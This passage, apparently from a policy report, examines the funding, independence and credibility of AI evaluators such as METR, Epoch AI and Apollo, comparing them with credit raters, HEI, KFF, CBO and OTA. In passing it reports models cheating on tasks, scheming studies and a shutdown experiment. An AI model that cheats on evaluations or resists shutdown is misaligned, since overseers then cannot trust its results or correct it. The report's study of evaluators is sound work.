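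The figures for the stock are Bass's own. The weakest part of his argument is the link between the stock and METR, which does not name Coefficient Giving among the donors on its website. Coefficient Giving did give about $1.5 million in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and Gyges reports that METR's latest funding includes $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving funds. Gyges suspects that everyone expected this money to reach METR but admits there is no proof. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million announced in August, it is about a seventh of the total, a loss that METR would feel but could survive.

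Bass's argument applies much better to Epoch AI, which gets nearly all its donations from Coefficient Giving and publishes rankings that compare Anthropic's models with those of its competitors. Epoch AI describes its methods publicly, and many of the underlying test results come from other groups, so outsiders can check the rankings. They have much less chance to check METR's work inside Anthropic. Epoch AI's funding therefore creates a stronger incentive for bias, but bias in METR's work would be harder to detect.

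METR's main reply to both accusations is that it takes no money from frontier AI companies. This answers only part of the criticism, because charities can pass on money from an AI company's investors, and an evaluator can share a company's beliefs without being paid by it. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too closely tied to the top companies, so the appearance of a conflict of interest already affects who might get official work.

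### Signs of bias in the results

Some of METR's best-known results fit neither the claim that the companies have captured it nor the claim that it is a front for the safety community. If the first were true, its reports should be too favorable to the companies, and if the second were true, they should make AI look more capable and more dangerous than it is.

In May 2026 METR wrote that it did not think Anthropic's report on automated research "adequately supports its conclusion" (METR 2026), a criticism from which Anthropic had little to gain. METR's 2025 trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down while they thought they were working faster. Companies that sell coding tools would not have hoped for this result, nor would people who expect AI to automate research soon. METR now presents it in *Why donate?* to potential donors.

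The other organizations have also published results that did not suit them. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. Palisade reported that several models never tried to cheat at chess without a hint, and AIPI reported that a legally enforced pause lacked majority support. Epoch AI, which owns AI stocks, found that none of the six leading models it tested could meet its standard for its own employees on any task.

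Inconvenient results are evidence that an organization does not publish only what its supporters want to hear. They are weaker evidence against milder forms of bias. An organization can report every result honestly and still choose questions that tend to produce the answers it expects. It can also leave out criticism. METR omitted some unflattering claims from the Frontier Risk Report, partly to protect its relationships with the companies.

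A skeptic could also point to METR's reviews of Anthropic. In May and again in November, METR disputed part of Anthropic's case on automated research but accepted its conclusion that the risk was low. That conclusion may be right, and METR gave its own reasons for it. But a reviewer that wanted to keep both its reputation and its access would write much the same thing.

METR's estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before is just as hard to interpret. It supports the case for stricter rules, but it could also impress investors in Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Because the estimate would help both of the interests METR is said to serve, it can't show whether METR serves either.

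Comparing evaluators with different sources of income could help show whether payment affects their findings. METR, which takes no company money, reported record cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, while Apollo, which generally asks companies to pay, gave the same model a fairly reassuring assessment. This contrast doesn't show that payment softens results, because the two groups measured different things, and a model can cheat on its tasks without pursuing hidden goals of its own. To test for an effect of payment, both groups would have to run the same evaluation on the same models and commit in advance to publishing the results.

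## Neutral suppliers of evidence in other policy fields

Researchers have used bond ratings to test whether a rating agency's judgments depend on who pays it. In the early 1970s, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated many of the same companies' bonds for the risk that the company would not repay. Moody's charged the companies, while S&P still charged the investors who used its ratings. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie found that S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began charging the companies in 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The increase came only in bonds that promised high fees or had weak credit, where an agency had most to gain from being generous.

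Credit rating agencies are one of five older suppliers of evidence whose history bears on METR, Apollo, Epoch AI and the others:

| Supplier | Who pays | How it gets its data | Does it recommend policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating agencies | Mostly the borrowers they rate | Borrowers supply much of it | No |
| Health Effects Institute (HEI), founded 1980 | The US environmental regulator and vehicle makers, about half each | Contracts with the researchers it funds | No |
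| KFF, in its present form since 1991 | Its own endowment, with foundations and individual donors covering about 30% | Its own surveys and analysis | No |
| Congressional Budget Office (CBO), founded 1974 | Congress | The law lets it request data from government agencies | No |
| Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), 1972 to 1995 | Congress | Government agencies and outside experts | It set out options without choosing one |

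None of the five recommended policies, yet rating agencies lost much of their credibility in 2008 and Congress stopped funding OTA. Epoch AI's refusal to make recommendations may help people trust it, but it would not protect Epoch AI from losing its credibility or funding.

### When borrowers pay for ratings

In the 2000s the agencies earned a growing share of their income from securities backed by mortgages. A bank pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the payments in layers. Investors in the top layer got their money first, so an agency could give that layer its highest grade, AAA, even if many of the mortgages were risky. The agency usually collected its full fee only if it issued the rating, and a bank that disliked a preliminary grade could try a competitor.

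The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of those it rated AAA in 2006, 83% were later downgraded. These figures show that the ratings were badly wrong, but not that fees were the reason. An honest agency that assumed house prices could not fall nationwide would have made many of the same mistakes.

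John Griffin and Dragon Tang came closer to separating error from generosity in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). They studied 916 collateralized debt obligations, securities that repackage other debts, and found that a leading agency had often allowed a larger AAA layer than its own model supported. The characteristics of the deals explained little of these adjustments, and the deals with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Taken with the evidence from the 1970s, these findings make it unlikely that honest error explains all of the inflation, though they don't show what the analysts were thinking.

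Openness about methods did not prevent this. Banks could run the agencies' models themselves and adjust a pool of loans until it just qualified for the grade they wanted. An AI developer that can see a benchmark, as OpenAI could with FrontierMath, has a similar opportunity.

Pressure on the agencies rarely led to an open dispute, because a dissatisfied bank could hire another agency. The US government did object publicly when S&P lowered its rating in 2011. In 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P over its earlier mortgage ratings. S&P called the lawsuit retaliation for the downgrade, but withdrew that accusation in 2015 when it settled the case for $1.375 billion.

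### Money from both sides of a dispute

HEI grew out of a dispute in the 1970s between the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry over the health science behind new emission rules. The two sides agreed to pay for research that both could accept. Greenbaum (2012), then HEI's president, described the arrangement to a House subcommittee in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*.

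The EPA's administrator and the industry must both approve the members of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) board, and no member may currently work for a sponsor. The original board included Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, and Donald Kennedy, who had run the Food and Drug Administration. According to HEI slides, the board appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors to approve them. The Research Committee chooses studies through open competition. The Review Committee, which has no part in running the studies, examines each study's results and writes a commentary on them.

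HEI publishes that commentary with the full results, including results that show no harm. Its contracts also entitle it to the data behind any study it funds. Researchers agree to this before anyone knows the results, so they can't withhold the data if the results are awkward.

The equal split gives neither sponsor a reason to expect favorable treatment, and makes it harder for either to dismiss a study that both have paid for. But HEI would lose about half its income if either the EPA or the industry withdrew. HEI is also slow. *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reported 49 research projects under way and only four completed, six years after the institute began.

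### Reanalyzing the Six Cities study

HEI's best-known work began with research it had not commissioned. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues published the Harvard Six Cities study, which had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other factors, the study found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study, using American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults, found a difference of 17%. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on both studies to set new limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimeter across.

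Industry and members of Congress wanted to see the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard and the Cancer Society, under pressure from the EPA, asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to arrange an independent reanalysis. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) explains how it did so.

HEI's board first appointed a panel of nine scientists to oversee the work. The board excluded anyone who had taken part in either study, and considered how close and recent other ties to the original researchers were. If candidates had spoken publicly about the new limits, it looked at what they had said and in what tone, rather than rejecting them automatically.

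Thirteen teams from the United States, Canada and Europe applied to do the analysis. The panel judged their expertise and then checked for three kinds of conflict: research meant to support one side of the dispute over the limits, close ties to the original researchers, and authorship of the EPA's own review of the science. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

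Everyone involved then signed a data agreement. The original researchers kept ownership of the data. The new team worked in a secure computing facility and had to return or destroy its copies at the end. The original researchers answered technical questions and could publish comments on the results, but they did none of the reanalysis.

Krewski's team checked a sample of the original records, repeated the calculations, and then tried other methods and variables. Its first results were very close to the published ones:

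| Study | Original increase in death rate | Increase in the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 26% | 28% |
| American Cancer Society | 17% | 18% |

The further tests did not overturn the link between particles and deaths, but some weakened it. In the Cancer Society data, the link shrank when the team allowed for sulfur dioxide, another pollutant, and for the fact that neighboring cities tend to have similar pollution and death rates. In the Six Cities data, it shrank substantially, but did not disappear, when the team accounted for the decline in particle levels during the study. The team also found that the link tended to be stronger among people who had not finished high school.

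HEI could therefore tell the industry that the original figures were sound and tell the EPA that particles were probably not the only harmful pollutant involved. It published both conclusions, though neither sponsor would have welcomed the whole report.

The political dispute continued after the reanalysis. Critics attacked the study as "secret science" because the health records stayed confidential, as Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes. A House committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data as late as 2013. By then, people who doubted the calculations had a good answer, but those who objected to the cost of the rules still had a reason to keep asking for the records.

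### Polls that opponents both quote

KFF, which has no connection to the health company Kaiser Permanente, combines health-policy research, polling and a newsroom. It accepts no money from the federal government or corporations, because it studies both, and it does not charge for its work. KFF says on its external funding page that this leaves it with fewer resources. Few other organizations could afford these rules, but KFF can because its endowment supports most of its budget.

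A poll from February 2025 shows how it handles a contested proposal. Republicans in Congress were considering whether to require people to work, or look for work, to qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. KFF (2025) found that 62% of adults supported the idea and 38% opposed it. It then gave supporters an argument against the requirement and opponents an argument for it:

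| What people heard | Total support afterward |
|---|---|
| No argument | 62% |
| Supporters heard that most recipients already work and that many could lose coverage over paperwork | 32% |
| Supporters heard that it would raise states' costs without much effect on employment | 40% |
| Opponents heard that it could reserve Medicaid for groups such as the elderly, disabled people and poor children | 77% |

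This design can exaggerate how far opinion would move in a real debate. Only supporters heard the arguments against, so those arguments could only lower total support, and the argument in favor could only raise it. Nobody heard both sides before answering again. The figures of 32% and 77% are better read as rough limits than as forecasts.

Politicians quoted the parts that suited them. In June the Senate Republican Leader's *Republicans Will Strengthen Medicaid for Future Generations* (2025) cited the 62% but not the fall to 32% or the finding that only 17% of adults wanted to cut Medicaid funding. A post on Republican strategist Karl Rove's website, *Americans Support Medicaid Working Requirements* (2025), listed the 62% and the 77%. On the other side, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 3 in 4 Oppose Medicaid Cuts* used a later KFF poll against the Republican plans, and House Energy and Commerce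 Committee Democrats' *Red Tape Requirements* (2025) cited KFF's policy research.

Selective quotation of this kind shows that people with opposite aims expect their audiences to accept KFF's numbers, though it doesn't show that every KFF question is fair. Anyone who suspects it can look up the rest of the poll. AIPI also publishes its full results, but it chose its subject because it wanted regulation, and its leaders run a lobbying group.

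KFF's founding president says in *Untold KFF History Volume 4* (Altman 2026) that testing arguments has never made KFF friends among advocates on the right or the left, because most policies poll well until people hear about the drawbacks. Support for a single public health insurer reached 71% when people heard that it would guarantee coverage as a right, and fell to 26% when they heard that it could delay some tests and treatments. Advocates who dislike such results don't pay for KFF's polls and can't stop it from running more.

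KFF also recruits respondents differently from AIPI, which uses web panels that people choose to join. Most of KFF's respondents came from a panel whose members were randomly selected and invited by mail or telephone, and it interviewed some people in Spanish. Random recruitment costs more and takes longer, but it reduces the bias that opt-in panels can introduce.

### Why Congress kept one office and closed another

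Congress created CBO and OTA within two years of each other to get expertise that did not come from the president's staff. CBO estimates what bills would cost and forecasts the budget. Swagel (2025) recalls in *Celebrating 50 Years of Congressional Budget Office* that its first director, Alice Rivlin, insisted that CBO should never tell Congress what to do. In Brookings' *40th anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office*, Rivlin remembered that the new agency had looked fragile and that the law gave little guidance on how it should work.

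CBO has since angered presidents of both parties. In 1994, when Democrats controlled Congress, CBO estimated that President Clinton's health plan would add $74 billion to the deficit over six years, although the administration had promised savings. In 2017 it estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026, and the White House attacked CBO's record. Some House Republicans then proposed abolishing the division that estimates the cost of bills. The House rejected the proposal 309 to 116, which means many Republicans must have voted against it.

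Congress has practical reasons to protect CBO. Congressional budget procedures depend on cost estimates, and without CBO lawmakers would have to rely on the president's budget office or argue over whose figures to use. The House and Senate Budget Committees use the estimates most, and according to doc.surf's *Congressional Budget Office*, they have historically shielded the agency from attempts to weaken or politicize it.

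Even a party that resents CBO's estimates can use them. The Senate Republican leader's 2025 page on Medicaid cites a CBO letter to senior Democrats three times for its estimates of who would leave the program. One estimate is that a work requirement would lead 4.8 million "able-bodied adults" to forgo coverage. Opponents of the bill could present the same 4.8 million as people losing their insurance, so both parties could use the number even though they disagreed about what it meant.

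The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied the likely effects of new technologies. It produced nearly 800 reports, all requested by congressional committees, and released each one to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*. Its oversight board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, Bimber uses OTA to argue that an expert body's behavior depends on the institution it serves. An office that answers to many committees, led by both parties over the years, has good reason to avoid taking sides.

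OTA could also resist pressure. In 1984 the Defense Department asked it to withdraw a paper that doubted whether space-based weapons could provide a near-perfect defense against missiles. OTA had outside experts review the paper and did not withdraw it.

In 1995 a new Republican majority, led in the House by Newt Gingrich, stopped OTA's funding. Republicans had promised to cut Congress's own budget, and OTA cost roughly $22 million a year. *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024), from Harvard's Ash Center, calls the saving largely symbolic. A contemporary newspaper article in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* reports two further explanations. Some critics thought that OTA duplicated work by other organizations, and others thought that the structure meant to keep it neutral had left it vulnerable. Members of Congress had already worried about duplication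 when they were first considering the office, as Kunkle notes in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited* (1995).

OTA closed because it "didn't have much political support," Robert Filner, a former Democratic congressman and historian of science, told CSRL, a group that wants to revive the office. No party had a strong reason to save a neutral agency. CBO was just as neutral, but Congress needed its estimates for bills it was already considering, whereas it could pass a technology law without an OTA report.

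OTA's legal basis did not save it either. Graves and Schuman (2019) point out in *Fact Sheet* that the office still exists in statute but has no money. CBO was protected because Congress could not easily do its work without CBO's estimates.

### What the AI organizations have and lack

The AI organizations do best at publishing their methods. METR releases the data and code behind its time horizons, Epoch AI gives away its database, AIPI publishes its questions, and Palisade keeps full transcripts. This has let outsiders reanalyze important results, including METR's time horizons and Palisade's shutdown experiment.

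None of this is possible for the most consequential work, which takes place inside AI companies. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, for example, was heavily redacted. HEI's reanalysis suggests a remedy. The public never saw the health records, but a body that belonged to neither side chose a second team to examine them. AI companies could let a second group examine the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality terms and publish whether it agreed with METR. Companies have trade secrets to protect as well as privacy, but METR's staff have already seen this material, so a few more readers would add only a little risk.

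Finding the second team would be harder in AI evaluation, a much smaller field in which many of the qualified people have worked, lived or shared an office with one another. HEI could choose among 13 applicants and still turn away those with close ties. Greenbaum warned against excluding good scientists just because industry or the EPA had once funded them, and evaluators could reasonably say the same about former employees of AI companies. But HEI could be flexible about past funding because it was strict about current sponsors and had a separate committee to check the work.

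None of the AI organizations is funded the way HEI is, although Anthropic has said it would prefer a shared industry fund or government money to paying evaluators itself. HEI shows that companies can pay for research without controlling it, but the government's half of the money was important to the design. Although AI companies compete, they all benefit if evaluators find their models safe enough to sell, so a fund that only they paid into would lack a sponsor with the opposite interest.

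Access to data is the weakest point for AI evaluators such as METR and Apollo. CBO can ask government agencies for data by law, and HEI writes its right to data into contracts before research begins, whereas METR and Apollo negotiate with companies that can refuse. Even where METR can publish its conclusions without permission, the company can still decide how much of the evidence others will see. Illinois's audit law will give auditors a firmer position from 2028, but developers will hire them, much as banks hired rating agencies, so the auditors' independence will depend heavily on the law's conflict-of-interest rules.

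### Where the comparison fails

Most of the older bodies had either an official role or something well established to measure. Congress created CBO and OTA by statute, and financial regulators wrote credit ratings into their rules. HEI's researchers could count deaths, and the two teams that disagreed about the Six Cities study still agreed on who had died. KFF drew on decades of survey research.

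AI evaluators often have neither a legal role in policymaking nor a settled measure. No law requires a legislature to consult METR or Epoch AI before it votes, so their position is closer to OTA's than to CBO's. Evaluators are also still working out what to measure. Apollo has changed its definition of scheming, and METR has replaced its set of tasks. Two capable teams could run honest tests for the same danger and get different answers. Copying HEI's board and committees would make such tests more trustworthy without making them better measures of the danger.

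Later events also expose the older bodies' mistakes, but they may not do so in AI policy. Investors eventually learned which bonds had defaulted, and anyone can compare CBO's forecasts with the actual deficit. If METR judges the risk of a catastrophe to be low and none happens, that is only weak evidence that the judgment was right, because a 1% risk and a 10% risk would both usually end without a catastrophe.

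AI also leaves much less time for checking. Harvard asked HEI for help in April 1997, and HEI published the reanalysis in July 2000. If the length of task that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double about eleven times in that time. A second team would therefore need a contract, a secure place to work and an agreed plan before the first team reported, instead of waiting for a public controversy to negotiate access.

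## Why specialists appeared, and whether they displaced generalists

No law created METR, Epoch AI or the other specialists. Their founders chose to start narrow organizations rather than new generalist strategy groups. Several explanations for that choice are plausible, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Officials wanted facts they could use at once | Specialists start after official interest rises, and write mainly for officials |
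| Funders preferred work they could judge | Funders move money from strategy research to measurement |
| Testing needs engineers and access to models | Testers need their own organizations, but data collectors and pollsters do not |
| Separating facts from advice made specialists more credible | Founders promise from the start not to recommend policies |
| Older hosts weakened | Founders start specialists because they cannot work at the older groups |

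### The surge of official interest

GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) describes policymakers waking up "quite abruptly" to the possibility that AI could transform the world. Epoch AI and ARC Evals were already at work by then, so this sudden interest cannot have caused their founding. Epoch AI also did not write mainly for officials at first. In its launch post, Epoch AI listed grantmakers ahead of policymakers among the people whose decisions it wanted to inform. Two of its first publications explained forecasting models from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

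The founders may still have seen the surge coming. Sevilla wrote in Epoch AI's 2025 account of itself that they had foreseen AI taking off and noticed how little public analysis of the trends existed. He wrote this after AI had taken off, so it is weak evidence of what the founders expected in 2022.

Official interest better explains the three organizations that started in 2023. Apollo Research said in its launch post that demonstrating failures would help lawmakers understand the dangers of deceptive AI. Palisade and AIPI set out to influence policymakers. The surge in official interest also helps explain why the two older specialists grew, since governments began asking for tests and data.

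But it does not explain why any of them specialized, because officials lacked advice as well as facts. According to GovAI, governments and companies felt pressure to act in 2023 but had few concrete proposals to choose from and struggled to hire experts. A generalist group can write proposals and train experts, as GovAI was doing. GovAI had also begun turning to practical questions before ChatGPT was released. *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team* (Anderljung, 2022) described a new team that would work out what governments and AI companies should do in the next few years.

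Some strategy writing was of little use to an official with a deadline. In a February 2023 post for AI Impacts, for example, Stein-Perlman (2023) discussed ten "strategy frames", or ways of thinking about AI strategy, and labeled the discussion exploratory. But AI Impacts also ran surveys of AI experts, so a small generalist group could produce usable numbers without becoming a specialist.

### Questions that strategy research had not settled

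Funders had their own reasons to want better evidence. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from 2020, explains that the grantmaker often could not tell whether achieving a policy goal would make a catastrophe more or less likely. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

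This "sign uncertainty" matters to a funder because a chance of harm lowers a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund many projects that might achieve nothing, but the possibility of harm often made a goal not worth funding.

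Luke Muehlhauser, who led these grants, described the problem in more detail in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Muehlhauser, 2021). He wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little agreement, even on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. He thought there might be less consensus than a few years earlier.

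Muehlhauser also found strategy research hard to commission, because few people shared his concern for the very long-term future and it was difficult to define a useful project for anyone who did not. Most of the recent research he had found especially informative was quantitative or empirical, such as studies of how AI improves with more computing power, forecasts of when advanced AI might arrive, and work on the supply chain for computer chips. But he also listed some big-picture work, Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a speculative book about a society of simulated human minds.

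The lack of agreement continued after the first specialists appeared. In October and November 2022, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 people with knowledge of the field how they would feel about funding each of 53 possible goals, and 107 replied. The paper still described limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck.

Epoch AI's work avoided part of Muehlhauser's problem, because a researcher can record how much computing power a model needed without sharing a funder's view of the future. The new organization's advisers included Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy and Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher whose work Open Philanthropy had funded in 2020. In its 2022 impact report, Epoch AI said it wanted to support better governance by gathering information about the timing of new developments and studying which "levers" could influence AI progress. The funder used the results,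 and Epoch AI (2026) quotes Muehlhauser as saying that his team often took numbers from its reports for their latest forecast of AI progress.

But funders did not move their money away from strategy research. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given GovAI nearly $3 million, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, compared with the $1.96 million it gave Epoch AI that year. It also recommended a grant of $828,049 to IAPS, mainly for staff. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, describes a later strategy that funds both model evaluations, to improve what they call "visibility" into AI, and strategic analysis, policy research and think tanks.

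Money was also slow to reach some of the specialists. Open Philanthropy had supported ARC, but METR describes the Audacious Project's 2024 grant, which came about two years after Barnes's team began, as its first funding on an institutional scale. Apollo launched with only starter funding and said it could use another $4 million to $6 million. If funders had been waiting for organizations whose work they could judge, they would probably have funded these two sooner.

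Open Philanthropy's two early accounts describe strategic questions that nobody had answered, and neither mentions a preference for work that was easier to judge. Measurement does not necessarily answer those questions. Epoch AI can show how fast training compute grows, but not whether slower growth would be safer.

### Engineers and access to models

The case for a dedicated body is strongest for testing. Evaluators need engineers who can build agents, as well as access to unreleased models. METR's website lists more than 25 technical staff, while GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 17 people in its whole research team. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to the leading models. When Apollo launched, it was already looking for ways to reassure developers that working with outsiders would not expose their intellectual property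 to theft.

Even so, ARC Evals tested GPT-4 while it was still part of ARC. The technical requirements explain why testing needed a dedicated team, but not why that team later had to become a separate organization. METR now says the world needs "independent institutions that can analyze the evidence". That is a reason to be independent of AI companies, not of a research nonprofit such as ARC. The statement is also recent, so it cannot show what Barnes had in mind in 2022.

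The other three organizations had no such requirements. Epoch AI's founders worked from published papers in their spare time, AIPI hired YouGov to ask its questions, and Palisade mostly tests models that any customer can use. A generalist group could have done any of this work.

### Neutrality came later

If founders had specialized to win trust, they would probably have promised early on to stay out of policy debates. Only Epoch AI has made such a promise, and it was not in the launch post. In 2022 Epoch AI said it would support AI strategy and research topics important for AI governance. One founder, Lennart Heim, was responsible for drawing out the policy implications of its research. Sevilla set out Epoch AI's rule against official policy recommendations in June 2025. The organization may have followed the rule informally before then, but neither the launch post nor the summary of its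 2022 impact report gives neutrality as a reason for founding it.

The rule has probably helped since. In Epoch AI's 2025 impact report, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI says Epoch AI is "highly trusted by all camps", at least among people who work on federal policy in Washington. Epoch AI chose which comments to publish, so they are not a fair sample of opinion. But Olvera's explanation, that people suspect less of an agenda in Epoch AI's work than in the rest of the debate, is plausible.

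Groups that do recommend policies have also won official roles and influence. GovAI's Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. IAPS (2025) reports that one American bill, the Chip Security Act, used its research on verifying where chips are, and that another, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, used its proposal for a whistleblower program. Separating facts from advice may win over readers who distrust advocates, but organizations can evidently influence policy without doing so.

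### What the loss of older hosts explains

Sandberg reports that Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018, but that much of it remained unspent because Oxford's philosophy faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later froze hiring altogether. It took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it, and FHI's staff jokingly named the effort of reading and writing that many emails "the Oxford", a unit of administrative work.

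FHI's hiring freeze began in 2020, early enough that it could have influenced the founding of Epoch AI and ARC Evals. It left people who wanted to work on AI risk with one fewer possible employer, and Sandberg says many junior researchers left. But few of the founders of the specialist organizations came from FHI. Besiroglu had worked there, while Barnes came from OpenAI and Ladish from Anthropic.

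FHI's most direct successor in AI policy, GovAI, was also a generalist group. It left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and later reported having more flexibility in hiring and fundraising. The trouble at Oxford therefore explains well why people wanted independent organizations, but it does little to explain why some of them specialized.

Other hosts also made it easier to start both generalist and specialist groups, because founders could get legal and administrative help without joining a university. A team at Rethink Priorities handled operations for Epoch AI, which called the team a core part of its success. GovAI had a similar arrangement with the charity Effective Ventures until 2024.

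The first two specialists appeared before the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed in November 2022, so the collapse cannot explain them. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) describes FTX's philanthropic arm as briefly a major funder of work on catastrophic risk. Losing that funder should have made it harder to start organizations, yet Apollo, Palisade and AIPI all appeared in 2023. Other donors may have filled part of the gap. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy said that two chaotic years had led it to expand its work on catastrophic risks.

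Different explanations fit different organizations. Epoch AI's founders had noticed missing data that at least one funder could use, ARC Evals needed engineers and access to models, and the other three began just as officials became interested. The dates and the technical requirements of testing are well established. The founders' and funders' motives are less certain, because the evidence is mostly their own accounts, some written years later.

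### Did the generalists shrink?

FHI is the clearest case of a generalist group that disappeared, but specialists did not displace it. Its hiring freeze began two years before Epoch AI existed.

Other generalist groups grew quickly alongside the specialists. GovAI had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024 and 30 at the end. By the end of 2025 it had 40, about as many as the whole of FHI at its peak. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* shows similar growth at the Institute for Law & AI, which does legal research and advises governments. For 2025, the available figures are:

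| Organization | Type | Staff in 2025 | Spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Generalist | Rose from 30 to 40 | $11.9 million, up almost 100% |
| IAPS | Generalist | Added 10 | Not given |
| LawAI | Legal research and advice | Rose from 20 to 28 | Not given |
| Epoch AI | Specialist | 21 full-time | $5 million, up 70% |
| AIPI | Specialist | Not given | $1.12 million |

GovAI spent more than Epoch AI and AIPI combined, although its total includes fellowships and the one-time cost of fitting out a London office. GovAI and LawAI publish growth figures partly to attract donors, and a group that had shrunk would have less reason to publish them.

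RAND is much larger and works on many subjects besides AI, so its total staff and budget are a poor measure of its AI work. But that work has attracted money and people. The Audacious Project's grant to METR and RAND would leave about $21 million for RAND after METR's share. Heim, one of Epoch AI's founders, went on to lead research on computing power at a RAND center. He had trained at GovAI, a generalist group, where he entered the field as a fellow and then joined the research staff.

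The generalists did not run short of applicants either. Applications to GovAI's main fellowship rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, and IAPS chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants. Experienced people are scarcer, and some have moved to specialists. Ajeya Cotra, who built one of Open Philanthropy's forecasting models, sat on GovAI's advisory board until 2024 and now works at METR. Peter Wildeford, who was chief strategy officer of IAPS in late 2025, now heads policy at AIPI. These moves show that the two kinds of organization compete for senior staff, but they are too few to show that generalists have lost more people than they have gained.

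Even if generalists grew, specialists may have grown faster, and funding announced in 2026 suggests they did. METR's $71 million in new commitments was roughly six times what GovAI spent in 2025. Coefficient Giving's October grant of $22.73 million for Epoch AI's general support was nearly twice GovAI's 2025 spending. However, commitments can cover several years, and a fair comparison would also need GovAI's 2026 income.

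Specialists may also have drawn some public attention away from generalists. Epoch AI counted 107 notable mentions in the media and reports in 2025, while IAPS counted more than 40 media features, though the two groups probably counted differently. Journalists can reuse charts such as METR's and Epoch AI's more easily than a long policy report.

GovAI and IAPS might have grown even faster without the specialists, and budget figures can't rule this out. But it is just as plausible that they would have grown more slowly, because the specialists' measurements gave generalists better material. In Epoch AI's impact report, Anderljung says Epoch is one of the organizations he cites most often.

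### Each kind took up the other's work

By 2025 specialists and generalists had become harder to tell apart. The specialists had all added other services, such as Epoch AI's benchmarks and METR's company assessments. Epoch AI also published GATE, a mathematical model of how AI automation could affect an entire economy, which is the kind of broad, speculative question that FHI used to take on. In the model, companies invest in AI hardware and research, the resulting automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment. Under some assumptions, the modeled economy invests more than a fifth of its yearly output in AI.

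In 2025 Epoch AI's staff also directly briefed members of Congress, congressional aides and British officials. To a busy legislator, such a briefing may look much like one from a think tank.

Generalists moved toward measurement at the same time. GovAI used a database of more than 200 surveys for a report on public opinion on AI. Its researchers worked on a randomized trial of AI tools for legal work, which found productivity gains of 34% to 140% on most tasks. In 2026 GovAI published a survey of 185 officials, most of whom used AI every day for routine tasks. GovAI's researchers also worked with METR's Chris Painter and others on STREAM, a standard for how developers should report their tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities.

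Generalist groups can use test results to estimate risk, as GovAI's Luca Righetti did in a December 2025 report. Several companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but the scores do not measure how much more likely an attack becomes. Righetti combined past cases, expert estimates and the frequency of similar events. He considered a model that raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helped them plan an attack.

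He estimated that such a model might increase the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%, which he equated to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the report and reached similar central estimates, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain. An evaluator could try to measure the 10-point increase directly, but the rest of the estimate depends on judgments about attackers and epidemics that model tests can't provide.
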